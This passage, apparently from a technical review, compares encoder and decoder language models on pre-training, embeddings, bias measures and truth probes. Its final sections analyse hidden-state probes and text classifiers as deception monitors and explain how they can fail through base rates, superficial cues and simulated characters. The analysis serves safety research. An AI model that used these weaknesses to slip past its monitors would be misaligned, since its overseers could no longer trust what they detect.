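In their main experiment, Charpentier and Samuel trained a single network, GPT-BERT, on both the masked and causal objectives. Under both, the model predicts each token from the position before it, so the same weights can work with a bidirectional or a causal attention mask. They varied the share of each objective in models with up to 119 million parameters and tested them with both masks. With bidirectional attention, 6.25% masked training was enough to raise accuracy on BLiMP, a test of grammatical judgements, by 4.2 points. With a causal mask, models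 with between one half and three quarters masked training did best, so learning to use later words helped even when those words were unavailable.

GPT-BERT won both text-only tracks of the 2024 BabyLM Challenge, a competition to train models on at most 100 million words. *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (2024) concludes that combining masked and next-token prediction clearly improves on using one alone. This seems to conflict with Artetxe and colleagues' result that mixing in masked tokens harms next-token prediction. The amount of text might explain the difference. GPT-BERT processed about 31 billion tokens drawn from 100 million words, so it saw each passage more than a hundred times. Masking hides different words on each pass, which may help prevent memorisation, but this matters less when most of the text is new. Charpentier and Samuel warn that their results may not hold for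 larger models and datasets.

### Causal training first, then masked training

In *Should We Still Pretrain Encoders with Masked Language Modeling?*, Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2025) report the largest study of how to combine the objectives. They trained 38 models with 210 million to 1 billion parameters, using the EuroBERT architecture and up to 100 billion English tokens in the main runs. They fine-tuned each model with six learning rates and five random seeds per task. The table gives average scores for models with 610 million parameters after 42,000 training steps.

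| Training | Classifying texts | Labelling names | Question answering | Retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masked only | 87.0 | 92.2 | 62.8 | 79.6 |
| 25% causal, then 75% masked | 87.9 | 93.1 | 67.8 | 79.9 |
| 50% causal, then 50% masked | 87.6 | 92.9 | 59.5 | 79.7 |
| 75% causal, then 25% masked | 87.1 | 92.9 | 61.4 | 79.8 |
| Causal only | 83.6 | 92.7 | 42.1 | 76.2 |

Masked training alone beat causal training alone on three of the four kinds of task, but starting with causal training and then switching to masked training was better than either. Causal models also learned faster at first. After 2,000 steps, the causal model scored 47.8 on retrieval and the masked model scored 30.6. The masked model didn't overtake the causal one until around step 20,000.

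The causal-only scores probably understate what causal models can do. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues fine-tuned every model with bidirectional attention for at most 1,000 steps, so the causal models had little time to adapt to the new mask. On ReCoRD, one of the three question-answering tests, the causal model scored 0.4 out of 100, which seems to reflect a failure to adapt more than its reading ability. The gap on SQuAD was much smaller, 77.8 to 69.4.

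The advantage of the mixed schedule also depends on which masked-only model it is compared with. All the models in the table that had masked training were trained with 40% of tokens hidden. With 20% hidden, masked training alone reached 87.6 on classification, 92.8 on labelling and 65.0 on question answering, which reduces the mixed schedule's lead to about 0.3 points on the first two tasks and 2.8 on the third. The mixed schedule might also improve with tuning. The reported confidence intervals reflect only the variation between fine-tuning runs, so a lead of 0.3 could be due to the random seed used in pre-training.

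In a second experiment, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues took two finished models, one causal and one masked, and gave each up to 22,000 further steps of masked training. The originally causal model then scored higher on classification (88.4 versus 87.5) and slightly lower on question answering (66.6 versus 67.7).

This appears to contradict the Ettin results, in which converted decoders stayed behind. Weller and colleagues reply that 100 billion tokens is a small budget, which favors causal training because the model learns from every token. The early lead of the causal models supports this explanation. With trillions of tokens, masked training has time to catch up, so the early advantage of causal training may no longer matter.

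The length of the conversion could also explain much of the disagreement. After only 2,000 further steps, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues' converted model was also behind on classification, 85.4 to 87.1. It caught up by 12,000 steps, or about 28 billion tokens. With 40% of those tokens hidden, the model had about 11 billion to predict. Ettin's conversion used more text, 50 billion tokens, but hid only 15% of them, which left 7.5 billion to predict. The Ettin decoders had also had 20 times as much causal training to overcome. To decide between these explanations, researchers could train a model on 2 trillion tokens, with a quarter of the steps causal and the rest masked.

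### Sentence embeddings

Many of the best models for sentence embeddings, which represent a text's meaning as a single vector, are converted decoders. In *What Makes Decoder-Based Sentence Embeddings Strong?*, Okada, Sugimoto and colleagues (2026) tested whether this success comes from the decoder design or the amount of pre-training. They trained encoders and decoders from scratch in Japanese and English, using about 10 billion tokens for the 0.5-billion-parameter models and 20 billion for the 1-billion-parameter models. They also included decoders of the same sizes already pre-trained on about 10 trillion tokens. They then gave all the models the same two rounds of training to place the embeddings of related texts close together. The table gives average scores on embedding benchmarks.

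| | Encoder from scratch | Decoder from scratch | Pre-trained decoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese, 0.5B | 62.07 | 57.13 | 62.81 |
| Japanese, 1B | 63.51 | 61.50 | 66.36 |
| English, 0.5B | 53.66 | 52.12 | 56.54 |
| English, 1B | 54.77 | 52.93 | 57.56 |

With equal pre-training, the encoder outperforms the decoder in all four settings. A decoder with about 1,000 times as much pre-training, or 500 times for the larger models, overtakes the encoder, although the small Japanese encoder remains better at retrieval, by 61.1 to 55.5. Most of the usual advantage of decoder-based embeddings therefore seems to come from more pre-training. No encoder in the study was trained on 10 trillion tokens, so it is unclear which design would perform better if both were. In the small English pair, the encoder's lead narrowed from 2.1 points a quarter of the way through the first stage of pre-training to 1.5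 at the end.

Okada and colleagues suggest that the quality and composition of the training text matter as well as the amount. They also adapted InstructLM-500M, which had trained on about 100 billion tokens, and Qwen2.5-0.5B, which had trained on about 18 trillion. Their reported gains imply averages of 57.7 and 57.2, so the model trained on 180 times less text did slightly better.

The decoders in this study used bidirectional attention during embedding training and in the final tests, so an inability to use later words at test time can't explain their lower scores. The remaining possible causes are what the models learned in pre-training, too little time to adapt to the new attention mask, and other differences in design. The encoders followed ModernBERT, in which two thirds of the layers attend only to nearby tokens, and the decoders followed Llama. Decoders based on Mistral and Qwen2.5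 also scored below the encoder, by 1.0 and 1.9 points, so a peculiarity of Llama is an unlikely cause.

Okada and colleagues think the pre-training objective is the main reason. They averaged the hidden states of all tokens to get a sentence's vector, and masked training teaches a model to build each of those states from the whole sentence. Voita and colleagues found that next-token models lose the identity of the current word in their upper layers, which suggests a further reason, since an average of such states may contain less about the words in the sentence.

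### Do internal statistics predict these results?

Okada and colleagues measured two properties of the sentence vectors that researchers often use to judge embeddings. Alignment is the average squared distance between the vectors of two texts with related meanings. Uniformity measures how evenly the vectors of different texts cover the space of directions. Its usual formula is

U = log of the average of exp(−2‖**x** − **y**‖²),

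where **x** and **y** are the vectors of randomly chosen texts, scaled to length 1. Lower values are supposed to be better for both.

Neither alignment nor uniformity predicted which model would score highest on the benchmark. The pre-trained decoder had the highest benchmark score in every setting but never the best alignment. Among the 0.5-billion-parameter models, the decoder trained from scratch had the best alignment and the worst benchmark scores. Uniformity got worse during embedding training in every model trained from scratch, from −1.80 to −0.99 in the small Japanese encoder.

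Uniformity is closely related to average cosine because the squared distance between two vectors of length 1 is 2 − 2cos(**x**, **y**). If every pair had the same cosine, a uniformity of −1.80 would correspond to a cosine of 0.55, and −0.99 to 0.75. Training the encoder for embedding tasks therefore probably made its sentence vectors more anisotropic, at least as measured by raw cosine.

Attention to later tokens didn't predict performance any better. Okada and colleagues measured the share of attention going to later tokens, which is 0 under a causal mask and 0.5 if attention is spread evenly. In the 1-billion-parameter English models, the share was 0.44 for the encoder and 0.45 for the matched decoder, although the encoder's benchmark score was 1.8 points higher. In the small English models, it was 0.22 for InstructLM and 0.52 for Qwen2.5, although the two performed about equally well.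 Performance and attention also changed over different periods of training. The large pre-trained English decoder's score on a sentence-similarity test rose from 0.39 to 0.84 in the first 100 steps, but its attention kept shifting towards later tokens until about step 3,000.

Outlier dimensions and attention sinks don't seem to explain why the encoders outperformed the matched decoders. In the 12 main models, no coordinate of the sentence vectors accounted for more than 0.5% of the variance, and removing the eight largest coordinates changed the similarity scores by at most 0.002. In the decoders' last layers, at most 7% of the attention went to the first token. These measurements were taken after embedding training, so the models may have had outlier dimensions or sinks before it. Sinks are also often strongest in earlier layers, and the attention figure covers only the last.

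Effective rank was somewhat more promising. It was between 37 and 40 for three small English decoders trained from scratch and between 40.9 and 42.4 for three pre-trained ones, which also had better embeddings. But the range is narrow, and all six models were decoders, so the comparison doesn't show why encoders beat matched decoders. Kulkarni and colleagues failed to predict performance from geometry, which is another reason for caution.

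Performance on other tasks predicted the embedding benchmark results much better than geometry did. Before embedding training, Okada and colleagues fine-tuned each model with its original attention mask on tests of sentence similarity, inference and common sense. In all four settings, the pre-trained decoder came first, the encoder second and the decoder trained from scratch last, the same order as on the embedding benchmarks. This is less surprising than a successful prediction from geometry would be, because the tests and the benchmarks require similar abilities.

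Ettin would allow a broader test. Apart from a study of gendered pronouns, Weller and colleagues compare the models by their task scores and do not report anisotropy, entropy or attention sinks. They released 236 checkpoints per model, so researchers could measure these statistics throughout training in encoders and decoders that saw the same text. To be useful, a statistic would have to predict which of two models does better at the same size and stage of training. A correlation with task scores would not be enough, because almost anything that changes steadily during training will correlate with improving performance.

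## What activation differences say about safety

None of the statistics that separate BERT from GPT-2 measures harmful behaviour. Researchers have made more specific measurements, such as how close a model's vectors for men are to its vectors for certain jobs, or whether a direction in its hidden states separates true statements from false ones. These can reveal information that a model's answers do not. But they have predicted behaviour well only under narrow conditions, and a result from an encoder has to be tested again on a decoder before anyone relies on it there.

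### Bias in word vectors and bias in use

The standard internal measure of bias is the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), which Caliskan and colleagues introduced in 2017. To measure gender bias about jobs, it needs a list of stereotypically male jobs, a list of stereotypically female jobs, and lists of male and female words. Each job t gets the score

s(t) = (average cosine with the male words) − (average cosine with the female words).

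The effect size is the average score of the male jobs minus the average score of the female jobs, divided by the standard deviation of all the jobs' scores.

One model can be far more anisotropic than another without being more biased on this measure. Suppose each word vector is the sum of an individual part of length 1 and a shared offset of length 3, perpendicular to every individual part. A cosine of c between two individual parts becomes (9 + c)/10 for the whole vectors, so cosines of 0.4 and 0.2 become 0.94 and 0.92. The differences between cosines and the standard deviation both shrink by a factor of ten, so the effect size stays the same. An outlier dimension that varies between words would not cancel out like this.

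Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020), in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, tested whether WEAT scores for word vectors predict bias in systems built on those vectors. They used word2vec and fastText, two older methods that give each word a single vector whatever its context. They made the vectors more or less biased by removing selected sentences from the training text or by moving word vectors closer together or further apart. They then trained hundreds of coreference and hate speech detection models on these vectors and measured the gap in precision or recall between groups. No relationship held in every task and language. Coreference systems built on word2vec showed a moderate positive correlation, but those built on fastText showed none.

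One reason may be that the two measurements concerned different biases. Katô and Miyao (2024), in *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings*, point out that one of the WEAT lists contrasts mathematics with the arts, whereas the coreference test is about jobs. They repeated the experiment with 45 versions of each kind of vector, using word lists taken from the output tests. The table gives the range of rank correlations between WEAT and the gap in the system's performance.

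| Bias in the system's output | Standard WEAT lists | Matched lists |
|---|---|---|
| Gender, coreference | −0.22 to 0.11 | 0.83 to 0.91 |
| Gender, hate speech | −0.25 to 0.24 | −0.14 to 0.33 |
| Race, hate speech | −0.17 to 0.08 | −0.23 to 0.24 |

Matching the lists made WEAT a good predictor for coreference but not for hate speech. Katô and Miyao suggest that coreference depends on links between individual words, which WEAT also measures, whereas a hateful word does not always make a tweet hateful. The high correlations come from vectors that the researchers altered using expanded versions of the same lists, so they are good evidence that changing these associations changes coreference bias, but weaker evidence that WEAT can rank unaltered models. Even vectors with a WEAT score of 0 produced a gap of about 0.1 in F1.

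Results for contextual models are also mixed. Cao, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2022), in *On the Intrinsic and Extrinsic Fairness Evaluation Metrics for Contextualized Language Representations*, compared 19 models, including BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2. Correlations between a contextual version of WEAT and four measures of toxicity or sentiment bias ranged from −0.42 to 0.67. Using word lists about toxicity raised the correlation between gender bias in the vectors and gender bias in the toxicity of generated text from 0.21 to 0.91, but many other correlations were still not statistically significant.

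The results for generated text also mix the two families. Cao and colleagues excluded seven models unsuitable for writing text, leaving four encoders and eight decoders. The encoders wrote by filling in masked tokens, and the decoders from left to right. If the families differed on both measures for unrelated reasons, a correlation could appear across all 12 models without existing within either family. Reporting the correlation separately for encoders and decoders would show whether this happened, although four encoders are too few for a useful estimate.

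The choice of test sentences can matter as much as the choice of words. *Choose Your Lenses* (2022) re-examined an internal measure of gender bias that had correlated strongly with several output measures. When the internal measure came from a different dataset, it explained only 2.5% of the variance in the output measure. *Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers* (2021), a survey of such measures, found that many are incompatible with one another.

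*Evaluate Bias without Manual Test Sets* (2025) proposes a bias score based on how a model represents concepts, and reports that its correlation with an output measure is 0.71 for Llama 3.1 8B and close to 1 for two Gemma models. An internal score can evidently track behaviour in some settings, but anyone using one for a new model or task would first have to measure the behaviour there, at least on a sample, to check whether the relationship holds.

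### Internal differences that do not reach the answer

A model can also represent groups differently without treating them differently. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (Fuentes and Mueller, 2026) studied this in three decoders. Fuentes and Mueller averaged the hidden states for sentences such as "I've studied this topic in depth for years", subtracted the average for sentences by novices, and used the resulting direction to score how strongly the model represents a user as an expert. They then asked the models career questions with a short description of the user added.

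The expertise scores varied with race, gender and income, although these should not affect them. The pattern differed between models. Gemma-2-2B gave higher scores to users described as White or Black than to those described as Hispanic or Asian, while Gemma-2-9B gave high scores to low-income, Hispanic and Black users. The reading level of the answers changed with income but hardly changed with race or gender.

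Fuentes and Mueller tested whether the direction affects decisions by adding it to the hidden states or subtracting it while the models judged 111 CVs for an IT job. The table shows the share of candidates each model recommended hiring.

| | Direction added | No change | Direction subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 74.6% | 49.6% | 24.8% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 78.4% | 78.4% | 52.7% |
| Llama-3-8B | 98.9% | 95.3% | 41.2% |

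Adding the direction to the hidden states can change decisions, but without this intervention, hiring rates did not differ significantly between demographic groups. In Llama, the rejected candidates often had higher expertise scores than the accepted ones. Fuentes and Mueller see the internal differences as a hidden risk that unusual prompts or further training might bring out. That is possible, but the added vector may have been much larger than the natural difference between groups. A more informative experiment would shift the hidden states by exactly that difference and check whether any decisions change.

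Abdullah X (2026), in *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage*, found a similar gap without looking at activations. Eight recent models guessed the social status of people with various Chilean surnames, and separately scored applicants whose records were identical except for the name. Gemini 3.6 Flash was 62 percentage points more likely to assign high status to elite surnames than to common ones, but its scores for applicants were practically the same. In five of the eight models, the surname's effect on scores was reliably smaller than a tenth of a standard deviation.

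Across the eight models, the correlation between the strength of the association and its effect on scores was 0.20. With so few models, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.59 to 0.79, so the correlation alone does not rule out a strong relationship. The near-zero effects on decisions are more convincing, because they show that a strong association can have almost no effect on a particular decision.

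### Pronouns in matched encoders and decoders

The Ettin pairs allow a cleaner comparison of encoders and decoders, because the models in each pair were trained on the same text. Weller and colleagues tested them on WinoGender, a set of sentences about people in various occupations. The models had to predict the pronoun in each sentence, which was stereotypically male in half of the sentences and stereotypically female in the other half. Encoders predicted gender-neutral pronouns much more often than decoders did. Both predicted male pronouns more often than female ones, though in decoders the share of male pronouns fell steadily as the models got larger.

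Weller and colleagues attribute the encoders' preference for neutral pronouns to masked language modelling. The attention mask could equally be responsible. The scoring might also contribute, because the researchers had encoders fill in a mask token but compared the probabilities of complete sentences for decoders. Scoring complete sentences for both kinds of model would show how much this difference matters.

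Weller and colleagues measured only the models' pronoun choices, so their result does not link those choices to any activation statistic. If the encoders turned out to have higher matrix entropy, entropy would correlate with neutral pronouns across the two families, but so would every other property that separates them, including the attention mask. Showing that entropy affects pronoun choice would require an experiment that changes entropy within a single model.

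Neutral pronouns are only a small part of fairness. A model could write "they" for every nurse and engineer and still rank men above equally qualified women for a job, so any claim about its fairness in hiring would require testing it on hiring tasks.

### A truth direction in both families

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, looked for a direction in the hidden states that separates true statements from false ones, which is more directly relevant to safety. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), needs no labels. It turns each question into a pair of texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No", and takes the hidden state of the last token of each. It then subtracts the average "Yes" state from each "Yes" state and the average "No" state from each "No" state, so that the answer word is no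 longer the main difference.

A linear probe converts the two states into probabilities p⁺ and p⁻ that the "Yes" and "No" texts are true. Training minimises the average over questions of

[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The first term is small if the two probabilities add up to about 1, and the second is small if one of them is close to 0. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give a loss of 0.01. Two probabilities of 0.5 also add up to 1 but give a loss of 0.25, so the probe cannot reach a low loss by always outputting 0.5.

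The loss does not determine which end of the direction means "true". Burns and colleagues tried both and reported the better result, so accuracy could not fall below 50%. The table gives their average accuracy on ten datasets, including movie reviews, news topics and common-sense questions. "Model's answers" are the models' own predictions, adjusted so that each answer appears equally often. The supervised probe learned from correct labels and serves as an upper limit.

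| Model | Kind | Model's answers | CCS | Supervised probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | Encoder | 64.3% | 62.1% | 79.8% |
| DeBERTa | Encoder | 76.3% | 78.5% | 86.1% |
| GPT-J | Decoder | 56.0% | 61.7% | 78.1% |
| T5 | Encoder and decoder | 58.8% | 71.5% | 84.6% |
| UnifiedQA | Encoder and decoder | 80.4% | 82.1% | 89.8% |
| T0 | Encoder and decoder | 90.5% | 77.6% | 90.5% |

T0 had trained on nine of the ten datasets, so its scores are not comparable with the others. For the other models, CCS averaged 71.2% and the models' own answers averaged 67.2%. CCS therefore found useful information in both families, but the table is a poor basis for comparing them because it includes only one decoder and because Burns and colleagues had first fine-tuned both encoders on the inference task MNLI. The fine-tuning was not always necessary, since DeBERTa scored about the same on Amazon reviews without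 it (93.7%).

When Burns and colleagues tried to mislead UnifiedQA by putting a series of absurd answers before each question, the accuracy of its answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS's accuracy rose slightly, from 82.1% to 83.8%. This suggests that a model's hidden states can remain accurate when its answers become less accurate. But the main test used hidden states from UnifiedQA's encoder. With states from its decoder, CCS's accuracy fell from 81.0% to 73.5%, nearly as much as that of the model's answers.

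These results don't show that decoders hide less knowledge than encoders. UnifiedQA's decoder is closer to the output than its encoder, and it received the text in a different form. GPT-J, the only decoder-only model, provided no test because the prefix made its answers slightly more accurate. Burns and colleagues also found that a prefix of correct answers had much the same effect, so UnifiedQA's answers may have changed because the prompt was unusual, not because the model was imitating false statements.

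### Truth or whatever is most prominent

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, showed that the loss is not specific to truth. Take any yes-or-no property of a question, such as whether it has an even number of letters, and let h be 1 if the question has the property and 0 otherwise. A probe with p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h has a loss of

[h − (1 − (1 − h))]² + min(h, 1 − h)² = 0,

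which is the best possible value. The proof does not show that training would find such a probe, or that a linear probe could compute every such property. But it does show that a low loss is not evidence that a probe has found knowledge.

Their experiments show that this happens in practice. They added the word "Banana" or "Shed" at random to movie reviews and gave them to Chinchilla, a decoder with 70 billion parameters. The CCS probes' accuracy at telling whether a review was positive fell to 50%, and many of them identified the added word perfectly instead. In a more realistic version, the prompt stated what a character called Alice thought of the review, and the probes predicted Alice's opinion rather than the review's sentiment. They found similar results for T5, using the output of its encoder.

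*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) explains that subtracting the averages removes the most prominent difference within the pairs, the answer word, but the next most prominent difference is not necessarily knowledge. Burns and colleagues had already found that the top principal component of the differences within pairs averaged 70.1% accuracy, almost as high as CCS.

The top principal component of the hidden states depends on how much variance each direction has, which can differ between networks that behave identically. An unsupervised search could therefore find truth in one model and an outlier dimension in another, even if both represent truth equally well. Standardising each coordinate reduces this risk but doesn't remove it, since Farquhar and colleagues standardised theirs and their probes still predicted the opinion of Alice, a character in the prompts.

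### From BERT to a current decoder

Some results transfer between models better than others, and a trained probe is the least likely to transfer because its weights are specific to one model's coordinates. In *CogBias* (2026), a study of cognitive biases in large language models, a probe trained on one model had an accuracy of 49.7% on another, no better than chance. The two models may represent the biases differently, but a rotation of the hidden states could also cause the failure. Learning a mapping between the models on separate data before testing the probe would help distinguish these explanations.

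A general finding, such as "a linear probe can recover grammatical number", is more likely to hold in both encoders and decoders than a more specific one, although the property may be readable from a different token or layer in a decoder.

Explanations of how a model uses information need the most caution when applied from encoders to decoders. Even if a decoder represents grammatical number as BERT does, it could compute verb agreement differently. Assuming a similar mechanism is reasonable only after interventions have given similar results in several decoders, including one close to the model in question. Until then, a result from BERT is a good reason to run the same experiment on a decoder.

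### From a readable state to a monitor

Developers could use a probe to monitor a model while it runs. Fuentes and Mueller cite recent work on such monitoring, including probes by McKenzie and colleagues (2025) that detect high-stakes conversations. A monitor can work even if the direction it reads doesn't cause the behaviour, as long as the two are reliably correlated in the deployed model's real conversations. A high score on test data is weak evidence that they are.

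In *CogBias*, probes classified texts with 100% accuracy for all 30 types of bias in one group, even at the earliest layer, where a model has done little processing. *CogBias* concluded that these probes had detected the wording of the instructions rather than bias. In a real conversation without those instructions, the probes might detect nothing. Checking the earliest layer is an easy way to catch this problem, although a probe can also rely on superficial cues that only become readable in later layers.

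Accuracy is also a poor guide to how many alarms would be correct, because most test sets, unlike real use, contain equal numbers of both classes. Suppose a monitor checks 100,000 answers for deception. The table compares an imaginary good probe, which catches 95% of deceptive answers and flags 1% of honest ones, with a probe that is right 78.1% of the time on both. The 78.1% is the accuracy of the supervised truth probe on GPT-J, used here only as an illustration.

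| Probe | Deceptive answers | Caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% caught, 1% false alarms | 10,000 | 9,500 | 900 | 91% |
| 95% caught, 1% false alarms | 100 | 95 | 999 | 9% |
| 78.1% accurate on both | 10,000 | 7,810 | 19,710 | 28% |
| 78.1% accurate on both | 100 | 78 | 21,878 | 0.4% |

If only one answer in a thousand is deceptive, even the good probe produces about ten false alarms for every correct alarm. That may be acceptable if an alarm leads to a quick second check, but not if it blocks the answer. An evaluation should therefore report the detection rate at a fixed, low false-alarm rate on ordinary conversations.

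A truth probe would also not detect lies by itself. A model that repeats a common misconception may represent the false statement as true, so the probe would not flag it, which is correct if the aim is to detect lies. A model that writes dialogue for a dishonest character produces false statements without deceiving anyone. Burns and colleagues did not test deception, and Farquhar and colleagues expect future methods to have trouble separating a model's own knowledge from that of a character it simulates. A convincing test would need cases where independent evidence shows that the model has the correct information but outputs something false, on topics absent from the probe's training data.

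### A separate encoder as a text filter

Encoders can also serve as safety filters that classify the text another model reads or writes. For example, Cao and colleagues fine-tuned models to detect toxic comments and hate speech. Such a classifier works with any model's output and doesn't need access to that model's activations, whereas a probe on hidden states normally needs new training for each model.

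A text classifier is limited to the text it receives. Suppose two models write "The bridge is safe", but one represents the claim as true and the other as false. The classifier must give both outputs the same score, however large or accurate it is, because its input is identical. A probe on the models' hidden states could in principle distinguish the two cases. A classifier may be enough when the harm is visible in the text, as in a request to write a threatening message.

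Text classifiers also make errors at different rates for different groups. In Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues' experiments, a hate-speech detector built on unmodified fastText vectors was 10 points more precise on tweets about men than on tweets about women, while one built on word2vec was 4 points less precise on tweets about men. These detectors were small convolutional networks rather than transformers, but any filter could have similar gaps, and an overall false-alarm rate would not show them.

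The most useful comparison would be to run a probe and a text classifier on the same conversations from the deployed model, with the same training labels and false-alarm rate. If the probe caught cases that the classifier missed, the hidden states would be adding information that the classifier could not get from the text. If both caught the same cases, the probe might still need less compute, but access to the model's activations would not have made monitoring more reliable.
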